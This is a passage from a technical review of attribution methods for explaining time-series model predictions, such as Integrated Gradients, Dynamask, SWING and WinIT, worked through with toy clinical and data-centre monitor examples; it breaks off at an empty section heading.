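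They also used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project to predict which task a person was performing. Each scan covered a task followed by a rest period, and networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70 per cent of the features that the plain LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the features identified by the network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the saliency maps, because the plain LSTM depended more on features found with another network than on those its own gradients ranked highest.

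Input-cell attention is only useful to someone who can choose the network's design. A hospital that wants to explain a monitor already in use would have to train a different one, and the new monitor might rely on different readings.

### Integrated Gradients and saturation

Integrated Gradients works on an existing network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

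$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the output to be explained, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. On the path from the baseline 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

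Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so its attributions for one prediction add up to F(x) − F(x′). For the monitor with the saturated gate and a baseline of 0, the reading of 10 gets the full 0.96. About three-quarters of that comes from the part of the path between readings of 4 and 6, where the gate is opening.

A program can only calculate gradients at a limited number of points on the path, usually 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. This may be too few for a memory that holds itself. In the third example, the prediction at lag 10 switches from low to high as the reading rises by about 0.001. Three hundred evenly spaced points between 0 and 10 would probably all miss that interval, and the reading would score almost zero. A user could detect the error because the attributions would no longer add up to the change in the output.

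### What the baseline costs in a sequence

With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients scales every reading in the record by the same factor at each point on its path. The relative sizes of earlier and later readings never change, so the method doesn't measure what happens when one part of the pattern is missing. *TIMING* makes this criticism and adds that the scaled-down records may be out of distribution.

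Scaling can also change which observation sets off an alarm. Suppose the toy monitor counts readings above 3 as spikes, with a steep slope at the threshold instead of a jump. A record contains a spike of height 6 at step 5 and another of height 10 at step 20. The first spike sets off the alarm at step 7, and the alarm stays on. To explain the prediction at step 25, Integrated Gradients starts from zero and scales up the whole record. The later spike reaches the threshold at 30 per cent of full height, when the earlier one is still at 1.8. This turns on the alarm at step 25, so Integrated Gradients attributes the alarm entirely to the later spike. Something similar may explain why Integrated Gradients marked later spikes as well as the first in Leung and colleagues' maps for Delayed Spike. However, gradient methods scored about as well on Delayed Spike as on the version without a delay.

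On hospital data, Leung and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients concentrated on the most recent hours, and they suggested vanishing gradients as the likely cause. A preference for recent hours on this task is not enough to show that gradients have failed, because the model may rely on recent readings. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, trained the same type of network on the same task. For the patients whom the model predicted would die, hiding the early hours had little effect, while hiding the last 12 hours changed every prediction.

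### TIMING

The TIMING method changes the path by keeping some stretches of the record at their real values and scaling the rest up from zero. An observation's score is its average result over many random choices of stretches, counting only those in which it was scaled. To save time, TIMING draws a new random choice at each point on a single path instead of calculating a full path for every choice. It takes about 0.04 seconds per patient on the hospital data.

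Suppose a risk score is the product of two readings, both equal to 1. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scales them together from 0 to 1 and gives each 0.5. If the second reading stays at 1 while the first is scaled, the first gets 1, because the score depends on it completely. If the other reading is equally likely to be held at 1 or scaled too, each reading gets 0.75 on average. The two scores then add up to 1.5, although the risk score only rose from 0 to 1. TIMING gives up completeness, the property that scores add up to the change in output, in order to evaluate each observation in several contexts.

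*TIMING* also argues that earlier tests underrated gradient methods. Those tests removed all of a method's top-ranked observations at once. Readings with opposite effects can then cancel out, as they can in WinTSR, so a method scores lower for correctly ranking both as important. On the mortality task, removing the top 10 per cent of observations by absolute Integrated Gradients score left 97.4 per cent of predictions unchanged. When observations were ranked by signed score instead, with the most positive first, 85.5 per cent were unchanged, a larger effect than that of any of the three recent methods in the comparison.

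One test removed 50 observations one after another and added up the changes. TIMING scored 0.366, Integrated Gradients 0.342, Dynamask 0.052 and WinIT 0.020. The test replaced the removed values with zero, which is also the baseline for Integrated Gradients, so it may favour gradient methods.

Most of TIMING's performance on the hospital data comes from ordinary Integrated Gradients. Keeping random single readings raised the score from 0.342 to between 0.350 and 0.354, and keeping whole stretches raised it to 0.366, with standard errors of about 0.02. The gain was much larger on boiler measurements, where the score rose from 0.752 to 1.578. SWING, another variant of Integrated Gradients, uses past observations in the integration path to explain changes in a prediction.

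### Dynamask

Instead of calculating a gradient for each observation, Dynamask searches for a small set of observations that is enough to reproduce the model's output. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted the idea from work on images. The mask is a grid with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature at each time step. A value of 1 leaves the observation as it is, and lower values move it towards a substitute. In one version, the substitute is the average of the feature over the surrounding steps:

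$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

Here $m_{t,i}$ is the mask value for feature i at step t, and $\mu_{t,i}$ is the average of feature i from W steps before t to W steps after it. Another version averages only the current and past steps, and a third blurs the series more where the mask value is lower.

Dynamask chooses the whole mask at once by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a\,\mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_c(M)$$

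The first term is the error between the original predictions and those from the masked record, summed over every step at which the model predicts. The second makes the mask keep a chosen share of the observations, called the area, and the third penalises jumps in the mask between neighbouring time steps. The two constants λ weight these penalties.

Dynamask can detect delayed signals because its error sums over all the predictions. If the mask smooths away the toy monitor's spike at step 5, the predictions at steps 5 and 6 don't change, but the alarm fails from step 7 on. Each missed alarm adds 3.74 nats to the error, so eight of them add about 30. Keeping the spike removes this error and adds one observation to those the mask keeps. Dynamask works without a specified lag because the sum covers any delay within the record.

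The mask doesn't record the lag either. A value near 1 for the spike means that some prediction depended on it, but doesn't identify which one. Explaining a particular alarm would require learning a separate mask with only that prediction in the error term.

To apply the area penalty, Dynamask sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones. With four observations and an area of one-quarter, the target is 0, 0, 0, 1. A mask with sorted values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has a squared distance of 0.06 from the target. A mask with 0.25 everywhere has a squared distance of 0.75, even though its values add up to 1, as the target's do. The penalty therefore pushes nearly all of Dynamask's scores close to 0 or 1, which makes the mask easy to read. The user can also train masks of different areas and keep the smallest one whose error is below a chosen limit.

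Dynamask still has some of the problems with gradients, because it learns the mask by backpropagating the error through the model. If a partly masked spike still saturates a gate, almost no gradient reaches the mask to change it.

Dynamask's success on Delayed Spike is more relevant here than its original experiments, which don't test delayed influence directly. In one, the output at each step depended only on readings from that step. Another used the State data, where the informative feature also comes from the same step. On State, Crabbé and van der Schaar reported an area under the precision curve of 0.88 for Dynamask and 0.56 for Integrated Gradients. When Enguehard repeated the experiment after finding problems in the original code, Dynamask scored 0.71 and Integrated Gradients 0.92. Dynamask still found more of the informative observations, with an area under the recall curve of 0.76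 against 0.45.

### Substitutes that remove too little or too much

A local average can fail to remove the information it is meant to hide. Suppose the toy monitor's ordinary readings are 0 and its spike has height 10. With W = 1, the average at step 5 is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, which still counts as a spike, so the alarm goes off even when the mask replaces the spike entirely with the average. With W = 2, the average is 2 and the alarm stays off. Whether Dynamask finds the spike can therefore depend on W.

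Enguehard describes the opposite error. If a series has a spike at regular intervals, an ordinary spike in the middle may be unimportant to the model's prediction. Smoothing it away breaks the pattern, which can change the prediction and make the spike look important. A better substitute would be another spike, and finding one requires looking beyond the neighbouring readings.

His method, Extrmask, trains a small recurrent network to produce the substitutes at the same time as it learns the mask. It minimises

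$$\lambda_1\|m\|_1 + \lambda_2\|\text{NN}(x)\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\Phi(x,m))\big)$$

NN(x) contains the substitutes and Φ(x, m) is the masked record. The first term keeps the mask small, the second keeps the substitutes close to zero, and the third keeps the prediction close to the original. Without the second term, the network could copy the real record into the substitutes, and the mask could then mark every observation as unimportant. Extrmask doesn't require the user to choose an area, but it is sensitive to λ₁. On State, with λ₂ at 1, raising λ₁ from 1 to 10 reduced the area under the recall curve from 0.75 to 0.16.

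On the hospital data, replacing Extrmask's top 20 per cent of observations with zeros reduced agreement with the model's original predictions to 94.3 per cent, compared with 97.5 for Dynamask. But a version of Extrmask that always used zero as the substitute reduced it to 95.1 per cent, so learning the substitutes accounted for only a small part of the gain over Dynamask. Enguehard's explanation is that many measurements change little during a patient's stay, so replacing one with the patient's own average removes hardly any information. Replacing it with zero, the average over all patients in this standardised data, removes much more.

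In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that even learned substitutes can stay too close to the original and reveal the class they should hide. Their method, ContraLSP, trains the substitutes to resemble those of a different group of records while staying within the range of real data. It also adds random noise to the mask during training, which pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1. A learned trend keeps the mask smooth over time.

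The results for ContraLSP vary greatly between tests. On artificial data in which the informative feature switches over time, *TIMING* reports an area under the recall curve of 0.851 for ContraLSP and 0.433 for Integrated Gradients. In the test that removed 50 hospital observations one at a time, ContraLSP scored 0.013, the lowest of 14 methods. *TIMING* attributes this to mask methods' tendency to give zero importance to observations that lower the predicted probability. Extrmask can't show the direction of an effect either, which Enguehard lists as a limitation.

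Yadav and Subbian prefer learned masks for monitors that predict at every step. They found that Dynamask's and Extrmask's scores varied less over time than those of other methods and rose as organ failure approached. Smooth scores are easier to read, but they are weak evidence of accuracy, particularly for Dynamask, which can directly penalise jumps in its scores over time.

### Enough to keep the prediction, but not needed for it

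A mask that preserves a prediction identifies observations that are sufficient for it but may not be necessary. In the earlier example, any one of three high heart rates kept the alarm on, so a mask that retains only one of the readings at steps 5, 6 and 7 reproduces the alarm. The penalty for keeping more observations favours keeping just one, and the other two can then score zero.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, compared three mask methods on one recording from an epilepsy data set. Keeping only the half of the time steps that each method ranked highest preserved the prediction in all three cases. Removing those steps instead reduced the model's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for its successor TimeX++ and 0.740 for their own method, TimePNS. The steps that TimeX selected were therefore sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

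TimePNS first learns a mask that preserves the prediction and a model of the hidden factors that produce the data. It then changes one factor at one time step, carries the change forward to later steps, and measures how much the original prediction weakens. Training steers the mask towards factors with a large effect. On three artificial data sets, TimePNS had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.75 to 0.92, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 for TimeX and 0.14 to 0.31 for Dynamask. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that repeating these changes takes a lot of computation.

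Carrying the change forward matters for the heart-rate monitor because changing any single reading alone would not turn the alarm off. If high heart rates usually persist in the data, lowering the reading at step 5 and carrying that change forward would also lower the next two readings and turn the alarm off.

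## Explaining why a prediction changed between two times

People who watch a monitor often want to know why the risk has changed since they last looked. A sepsis risk of 75 per cent means the patient is improving if it was 90 per cent before, and getting worse if it was 50 per cent. Kim and colleagues use this example to show why explaining only the current prediction may not be enough. If the risk falls from 90 to 70 per cent, an ordinary explanation of the 70 per cent may still list the readings that keep the risk high, but the doctor wants to know what brought it down.

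In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) asked the same question about a model that carries a state from step to step. A doctor who receives an alert may have a long series of events to review since she last saw the patient, so the explanation should attribute the rise in predicted risk to a few relevant past inputs.

FIT also explains a change, but it attributes all of it to readings that have just arrived. That can't be right in a case Kim and colleagues describe, where the risk rises from 80 to 85 per cent at a step with no new measurements. The hospital system has only repeated old values, so the cause must be something the model read earlier.

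### Why subtracting two explanations can fail

For many methods, subtracting the explanation of the earlier prediction from that of the later one doesn't explain the change, because the scores don't measure how much each observation adds to a prediction. Suppose a patient's risk is normally 0.02, and a spike raises it to 0.60 at step 6 and 0.98 at step 7. Dynamask would keep the spike for both predictions, with a mask value near 1 each time. Subtracting these values gives the spike a score of about zero, even though it caused the rise from 0.60 to 0.98.

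Subtracting the inputs doesn't work either. If a heart rate goes from 80 to 90, the difference is 10, and the model's response to a heart rate of 10 has little to do with the change in risk.

Delta-XAI, the framework that Kim and colleagues propose, treats the change itself as the output to explain. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the earlier and later prediction times, and let W be the length of the model's look-back window. A wrapper function g runs the model f on both windows and returns the difference:

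$$g(X_{b_1-W+1:b_2}) = f(X_{b_2-W+1:b_2}) - f(X_{b_1-W+1:b_1})$$

The input to g is all the data that the two windows cover. Any method that can explain one output of f can then explain g. A removal method, for example, replaces an observation once, reruns the model on both windows and records how much the difference changes. In the spike example, the difference is 0.38 with the spike and 0 without it, so the spike scores 0.38. An observation that adds the same amount to both predictions scores zero, so the explanation leaves out readings that have kept the risk high all along.

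Kim and colleagues applied the wrapper to 14 existing methods. Ten needed no changes, and four, including FIT, needed small ones. To compare the wrapper with subtraction, they removed the 50 observations that Dynamask ranked highest for each change in a hospital model's prediction. The total effect was 0.0117 with the wrapper and 0.0001 with subtracted masks.

By default, Delta-XAI explains the outcome whose probability rose most, so the meaning of a score's sign depends on which outcome that is. When the risk of sepsis falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the explained outcome is "no sepsis", whose probability rises by 20 points. A positive score then means that a reading lowered the risk of sepsis.

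### New, shared and dropped observations

Subtracting the attributions at one time from those at another explains the change in prediction for some methods, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. These methods are linear: their attributions for the difference between two outputs equal the difference between their attributions for each output, even if the model itself is not linear. A program can therefore compute the attributions for each prediction once and reuse them for any pair of times.

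These methods also satisfy completeness, and if both predictions have the same baseline, the model's output on that baseline cancels when we subtract. Write $f_b$ for the prediction at step b, and $\varphi(a \mid b)$ for the total attribution of all features at step a for that prediction. Grouping the observations by the windows they belong to gives the decomposition theorem:

$$f_{b_2}-f_{b_1} = \underbrace{\sum_{a=b_1+1}^{b_2}\varphi(a\mid b_2)}_{\text{newly arrived}} + \underbrace{\sum_{a=b_2-W+1}^{b_1}\big[\varphi(a\mid b_2)-\varphi(a\mid b_1)\big]}_{\text{in both windows}} - \underbrace{\sum_{a=b_1-W+1}^{b_2-W}\varphi(a\mid b_1)}_{\text{dropped out}}$$

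A prediction changes because new observations arrive, observations in both windows contribute a different amount than before, and old observations leave the window. Kim and colleagues call the second of these changes the delayed effect. They require the gap between the predictions to be shorter than W, since otherwise the windows share no observations.

The theorem assumes linearity, completeness and a fixed baseline. The sum requires only completeness and the fixed baseline. Linearity makes the subtracted scores the same as those the wrapper would give.

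Suppose a model reads the last three values of one feature and sums them with weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, from oldest to newest. The series is 0, 0, 1, 0. At step 3 the window is 0, 0, 1 and the prediction is 0.3. At step 4 the window is 0, 1, 0 and the prediction is 0.6. With a baseline of zero, the new reading at step 4 contributes nothing, and neither did the reading at step 1, which has dropped out of the window. The reading of 1 at step 3 contributed 0.3 to the earlier prediction and contributes 0.6 to the later one, so the whole rise of 0.3 is a delayed effect of that reading.

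If the readings before and after this series are also 0, the 1 produces four changes as it passes through the window:

| Prediction times | Prediction | Newly arrived | In both windows | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0 to 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.6 to 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The subtraction has to match observations by when they occurred, not by their position in the window. The 1 is in the newest position at step 3 and the middle position at step 4. Subtracting position by position would give the middle position +0.6 and the newest position −0.3, as if two observations had moved the prediction in opposite directions.

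### What the delayed part includes

The total in the theorem doesn't depend on the baseline, but the split into three parts does. With a baseline of 0.5 for every reading, the new 0 at step 4 contributes −0.15, the shared observations +0.40 and the dropped 0 at step 1 +0.05. These still add up to 0.3. The whole rise therefore counts as delayed only relative to a baseline of zero.

In a nonlinear model, the delayed part can also depend on new data, so it does not measure the change that would have happened without that data. In the circulatory failure monitor, a high lactate result arrives at step 5, and the alarm goes off when blood pressure drops at step 7. Shapley values divide the rise of 0.96 equally between the two readings. The lactate result is in both windows and its contribution goes from 0 to 0.48, so under the theorem, half the rise is delayed effect. But the alarm would have stayed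 off if the pressure had not dropped.

The part of the change assigned to older observations does not contain all the delayed influence on the later prediction. If the two predictions are six steps apart, an observation from just after the earlier one counts as newly arrived, even though it affects the later prediction at a lag of five. An observation with a steady influence contributes the same amount to both predictions, so it adds nothing to any part of the change.

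The theorem also assumes windows of equal length. Some recurrent networks process each record from its first step, so the input gets longer at every prediction. No observations leave the input, but the network's output on an all-zero record may depend on the record's length. If it does, the two baseline outputs don't cancel, and part of the change can't be attributed to any observation.

### DeltaSHAP and the effect of the newest readings

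DeltaSHAP scores only the newest readings and explains a different quantity. Kim and colleagues subtract the model's output on the current window with those readings missing from its output on the full window, then divide the difference among the newly measured features.

This works well when a new measurement causes the change. In one intensive-care record, DeltaSHAP identified a fall in oxygen saturation from 92 to 60 per cent as a key reason for the change in risk.

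For the series 0, 0, 1, 0, DeltaSHAP gives the wrong sign. The prediction rises from 0.3 at step 3 to 0.6 at step 4, but DeltaSHAP gives the new reading a score of −0.3. It replaces that reading with the last known value, 1, so the window becomes 0, 1, 1 and the output is 0.9. It then subtracts 0.9 from the real output, 0.6. This score leaves out the rise from 0.3 to 0.9 that comes from moving the window forward and repeating the last value.

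If a step adds no new measurements, the real and filled windows are identical, so DeltaSHAP has no difference to attribute, even if the prediction has changed. This happens in the example where the risk rose from 80 to 85 per cent.

DeltaSHAP's scores add up to the difference it explains. Kim and colleagues include a final rescaling step to guarantee this, but the step should have almost no effect because the contributions along each sampled order already add up to the total. When they left it out, their test results hardly changed. As with WinIT, the fact that the scores add up correctly is not evidence that a method has explained the right quantity.

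### SWING

Kim and colleagues introduce Shifted Window Integrated Gradients (SWING) with Delta-XAI. This three-component method avoids unrealistic scaled-down records by following a path through the patient's own recent history.

**A recent window as the baseline.** For the window that ends at step b, the baseline is the window that ends at step b − 1. The path changes each position gradually from its previous value to its current one. On its own, this breaks completeness because the two predictions have different baselines. The attributions add up to

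$$(f_{b_2} - f_{b_2-1}) - (f_{b_1} - f_{b_1-1})$$

The attributions for the change in prediction between two consecutive steps would add up to the difference between two one-step changes. In the example, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.3 at step 3 and from 0.3 to 0.6 at step 4. The two rises are equal, so the attributions for the change from step 3 to step 4 would add up to zero.

**Four paths.** SWING therefore pairs each baseline with each of the two windows it compares. For each baseline, it subtracts the attributions on the path to the earlier window from those on the path to the later one, and then it averages the two results. The attributions along a path add up to the output at its end minus the output at its start, so the total is

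$$\tfrac12\big[(f_{b_2}-f_{b_1-1})-(f_{b_1}-f_{b_1-1})\big]+\tfrac12\big[(f_{b_2}-f_{b_2-1})-(f_{b_1}-f_{b_2-1})\big]=f_{b_2}-f_{b_1}$$

Each baseline output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so each cancels out and completeness holds. The first version of Kim and colleagues' proof mistakenly lists the earlier baseline for all four paths when two start from the later one, but this doesn't affect the result.

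The example gives the same answer in numbers:

| Path starts at the window ending at | Path ends at the window ending at | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Step 4 | 0.6 |
| Step 2 | Step 3 | 0.3 |
| Step 3 | Step 4 | 0.3 |
| Step 3 | Step 3 | 0 |

The total is half of (0.6 − 0.3) plus half of (0.3 − 0), or 0.3. For neighbouring predictions, the later baseline is the same as the earlier window, so one path has no length.

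When the two predictions are far apart in time, a straight path between their windows could again pass through unrealistic data, so SWING moves from each window to the next instead. For predictions six steps apart, the longest path has seven segments and passes through six real windows on the way.

The points between two real windows are still artificial. Suppose one window is 0, 0, 10 and the next is 0, 10, 0. The point halfway between them is 0, 5, 5, which has two spikes of height 5 instead of one of height 10. SWING probably stays closer to real data than a path from zero does, but it blends single sharp spikes badly. The default 50 sample points per path are also sparse over long gaps, with only two per leg when the predictions are 24 steps apart.

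### Reading SWING's scores

SWING scores an observation by comparing it with the value previously in its position, which can produce unexpected results. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) explains how to place the four sets of attributions on a common time axis. With this alignment, the scores for the change from step 3 to step 4 are +0.45 for the 1 at step 3 and −0.15 for the new 0 at step 4. With a zero baseline, they were +0.3 and 0. The new 0 now has a negative score because it replaces a 1 on one of the paths.

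| Method | Observation at step 3 | Observation at step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| SWING | +0.45 | −0.15 | +0.30 |
| DeltaSHAP | not scored | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Over a longer gap, from step 3 to step 5, the prediction falls from 0.3 to 0.1. With a zero baseline, the 1 at step 3 gets the full −0.2. SWING also gives it −0.2, but adds +0.3 for the 0 at step 2 and −0.3 for the 0 at step 4. One path runs backward from the window ending at step 4 to the window ending at step 3. Along it, the middle position changes from 1 to 0, and the reading at step 2 gets the credit for that change. The extra scores cancel in the total, but a user who looked only at the ranking would see two ordinary readings above the reading that mattered, the 1 at step 3.

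With a fixed baseline, each observation's scores for successive changes also add up to its score for the whole change. SWING guarantees this only for the totals. It is still skew-symmetric, meaning that explaining a change backward gives the same scores with opposite signs.

Kim and colleagues tested SWING's components on predictions 24 steps apart and found that the benefit of the four paths was mixed. Leaving out the added paths increased the effect of removing the top-ranked observations, which is desirable, but it also increased the effect of removing the bottom-ranked ones, which should be small. Starting one step back gave a better balance than starting three, five or ten steps back.

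### How the question differs from WinIT's

WinIT measures how much an observation mattered over a stretch of time, while Delta-XAI explains why a prediction changed between two times. In the pairwise influence table, WinIT averages several cells along a row. Explaining a change from $b_1$ to $b_2$ means subtracting the cell in column $b_1$ from the cell in column $b_2$ in every row.

The 1 at step 3 contributes 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to the predictions at steps 3, 4 and 5. If the substitutes are zeros, WinIT doubles these numbers because it counts both outcomes, and with N = 3 it reports the average of the doubled numbers, 0.67. Explaining each successive change in the prediction gives the same observation scores of +0.3, +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1. These scores show that its influence grew and then faded, which the average doesn't show. But they add up to zero, so their sum can't replace WinIT's measure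 of overall importance.

In the toy monitor, the spike at step 5 gets full credit for the change from step 6 to step 7. After that the prediction stays at 0.98, so the spike scores zero for every later change, even though the alarm still depends on it completely. WinIT counts the spike's effect on each of those later predictions. A nurse who arrives at step 10 and asks why the alarm is on needs an explanation of the prediction at step 10, because the prediction has not changed since step 9.

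Which output to explain is a separate choice from which attribution method to use. Kim and colleagues ran WinIT through the wrapper, which makes its removals explain a change in the prediction.

### Deciding when to recompute an explanation

A monitor that makes a new prediction every few seconds produces a new change to explain each time. SWING took about 0.35 seconds per explanation in Kim and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.08 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* addresses this computational load in data centres, where sensors continuously report temperature and power. It keeps SWING as the attribution method and adds a controller that decides when to run it.

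The controller tracks a moving average μ of the model's anomaly score and a moving average σ of the score's distance from μ. It computes a new explanation when

$$|f_b - \mu_{b-1}| > k\,\sigma_{b-1}$$

For temperature, k is 2.5. If the average score is 0.10 and the typical distance is 0.02, a score of 0.14 doesn't trigger a new explanation but a score of 0.16 does. The controller also runs SWING when the sensor readings change by an unusual amount, or when the stored explanation is 60 steps old, which is ten minutes at one reading every ten seconds.

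At other steps the display shows the last explanation, labelled as cached. Without the label, an operator could mistake an explanation of an earlier rise for one of the present fall. For temperature, the cached values shrink by 3 per cent per step, to 54 per cent of their original size after 20 steps. Rajkumar and colleagues do not claim that a cached explanation adds up to the current change.

On 48 hours of simulated readings, the controller ran SWING at 8.1 per cent of steps for temperature and 4.6 per cent for power. In a shorter timing test, where 17 of 101 steps needed a new explanation, the average time per step fell from 62.6 to 9.8 milliseconds. Even 62.6 milliseconds is under 1 per cent of the ten seconds between readings, so the speedup matters mainly when one processor has to explain the scores of many machines.

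Because the controller skips steps, it could miss faults. In the held-out part of the simulation, 12 of 13 fault periods received at least one new explanation, after an average of 34 seconds for temperature and 9 seconds for power. On public server data, Rajkumar and colleagues compared the controller with schedules that ran SWING equally often but at regular or random times. The controller covered every fault on three machines, while the regular schedule covered 83 per cent and the random one 86 per cent. On a second data set, the controller covered 75 per cent of faults, the regular schedule 53 per cent and the random one 40 per cent.

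These results measure timing and don't show whether the explanations are right. For 50 changes in the temperature score, Rajkumar and colleagues also replaced the eight values that SWING ranked highest with zeros. On average, the change grew slightly instead of shrinking, whereas it shrank when they used the ranking from Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The test used one trained model, replacing values with zeros may favour a method with a zero baseline, and their version of SWING starts five steps back instead of one. Even so, the test doesn't support the idea that SWING identifies the causes of a change better than simpler methods.

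A delayed effect can trigger the controller even when the sensors are quiet, because the rule above uses the score. But Rajkumar and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can miss a change in the reasons for a steady score, such as when one fault fades as another grows. Slow drifts are also hard to explain, because each new explanation covers only the change since the previous step. If a score climbs by 0.01 per step for 30 steps, each explanation accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.30 rise. To explain the whole rise, an operator would have to choose an earlier starting point for the comparison.

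## Direct influence and influence passed on through later observations

An early observation can influence a later prediction even when the model doesn't use it directly. Suppose a feature is 0 through step 4 and 1 from step 5 onward. A monitor reads only the latest value and gives an alarm probability of 0.98 for a 1 and 0.02 for a 0. Its prediction at step 7 therefore depends directly only on the reading at step 7.

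WinIT's difference score still gives all the credit to step 5. When WinIT removes the reading at step 7, the generator fills it in based on the earlier readings, which include 1s at steps 5 and 6. If the generator has learned that this feature rarely changes, it fills in another 1 and the alarm stays on. The same happens when WinIT removes steps 6 and 7. The alarm turns off only when WinIT also removes step 5, because the remaining readings are all 0 and the generator fills in more zeros. The one reading that the monitor used therefore gets a score of 0, as the scores for steps 5, 6 and 7 are 1.92, 0 and 0.

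Direct influence is the effect an observation has on a prediction when all other observations keep their values. Passed-on influence reaches the prediction only because the observation helps determine later ones, as when changing an early word leads a language model to write a different continuation. The reading at step 5 has only passed-on influence here. Leung and colleagues intended the score to behave roughly this way, since they describe it as capturing "the moment of the feature change" that would cause the predictions to change.

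The difference score alone can't show which kind of influence it has found. Three different monitors get identical scores on this series:

| What the monitor reads at step 7 | WinIT scores for steps 5, 6, 7 | Scores when a 0 replaces one reading at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the value from two steps earlier | 1.92, 0, 0 | 1.92, 0, 0 |
| Whether any of the last three values is 1 | 1.92, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
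| Only the latest value | 1.92, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.92 |

Replacing single readings with a fixed value distinguishes the three monitors, though it has the problems with repeated information and implausible records described earlier. Only the first monitor relies on delayed influence alone, and in the third the delay is entirely in the data.

WinIT also counts only some of the influence passed on through later observations, because it leaves all other features at their real values. If a drug given at step 5 lowers blood pressure at steps 6 and 7, and the monitor uses only blood pressure, removing the drug record doesn't change its output, so the drug scores zero.

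### Three small models

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* treats credit for passed-on influence as an error. This July 2026 preprint bases its argument on a series of just two readings, where the second depends partly on the first:

$$x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon$$

Here δ sets how much of the first reading carries over, and ε is random noise with a variance of 1. A model reads both values and forecasts the third. The preprint compares three models:

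$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

The first model does not use $x_1$, and the second uses it directly. The third has $x_1$ in its formula, but the preprint tests it on a series without noise, where $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$. This makes the term in brackets zero, so $f_3$ gives the same forecast as $f_1$ on every series that can occur.

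If $x_1$ rises by 1, $x_2$ rises by δ on average. The effect on each forecast splits as follows:

| Model | Direct effect of $x_1$ | Effect passed on through $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | βδ | βδ |
| $f_2$ | γ | βδ | βδ + γ |
| $f_3$ | −γδ | (β + γ)δ | βδ |

The preprint sets two conditions for a good attribution method. On-manifold evaluation requires scores to depend only on how the model behaves on inputs that can occur, so $f_1$ and $f_3$ must get the same scores on the noiseless series. Conditional separation requires an observation to score zero if it adds no information about the forecast once the other inputs are known. Under these conditions, $x_1$ should score zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above zero for $f_2$.

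### What the preprint found

The table shows the average score each method gave to $x_1$.

| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
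| Integrated Gradients (both versions) | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The first three methods adapt Shapley values, and TS-MULE fits a simple local model to the effects of removing stretches of the series. The gradient methods fail only on $f_3$, because they measure the effect of changing $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed, a change that never occurs in the noiseless series. WinIT and FIT instead miss the direct effect in $f_2$.

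Dynamask is the only method with three correct results, and one of them depends on a score of 0.01. TS-MULE fails on $f_1$ because of a score of the same size. With differences this small, sampling noise could decide which methods pass.

The results also conflict with one of the preprint's theorems, that Shapley values credit $x_1$ for a model like $f_1$ whether the method draws substitutes independently of the remaining readings (the marginal version) or based on them (the conditional version). The theorem holds only for the conditional version. With marginal substitutes, changing $x_1$ never changes $f_1$, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is exactly zero, which matches KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 on $f_1$. With conditional substitutes, knowing $x_1$ shifts the expected forecast by $\beta\delta x_1$, and averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ half of that.

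### Working out WinIT's score by hand

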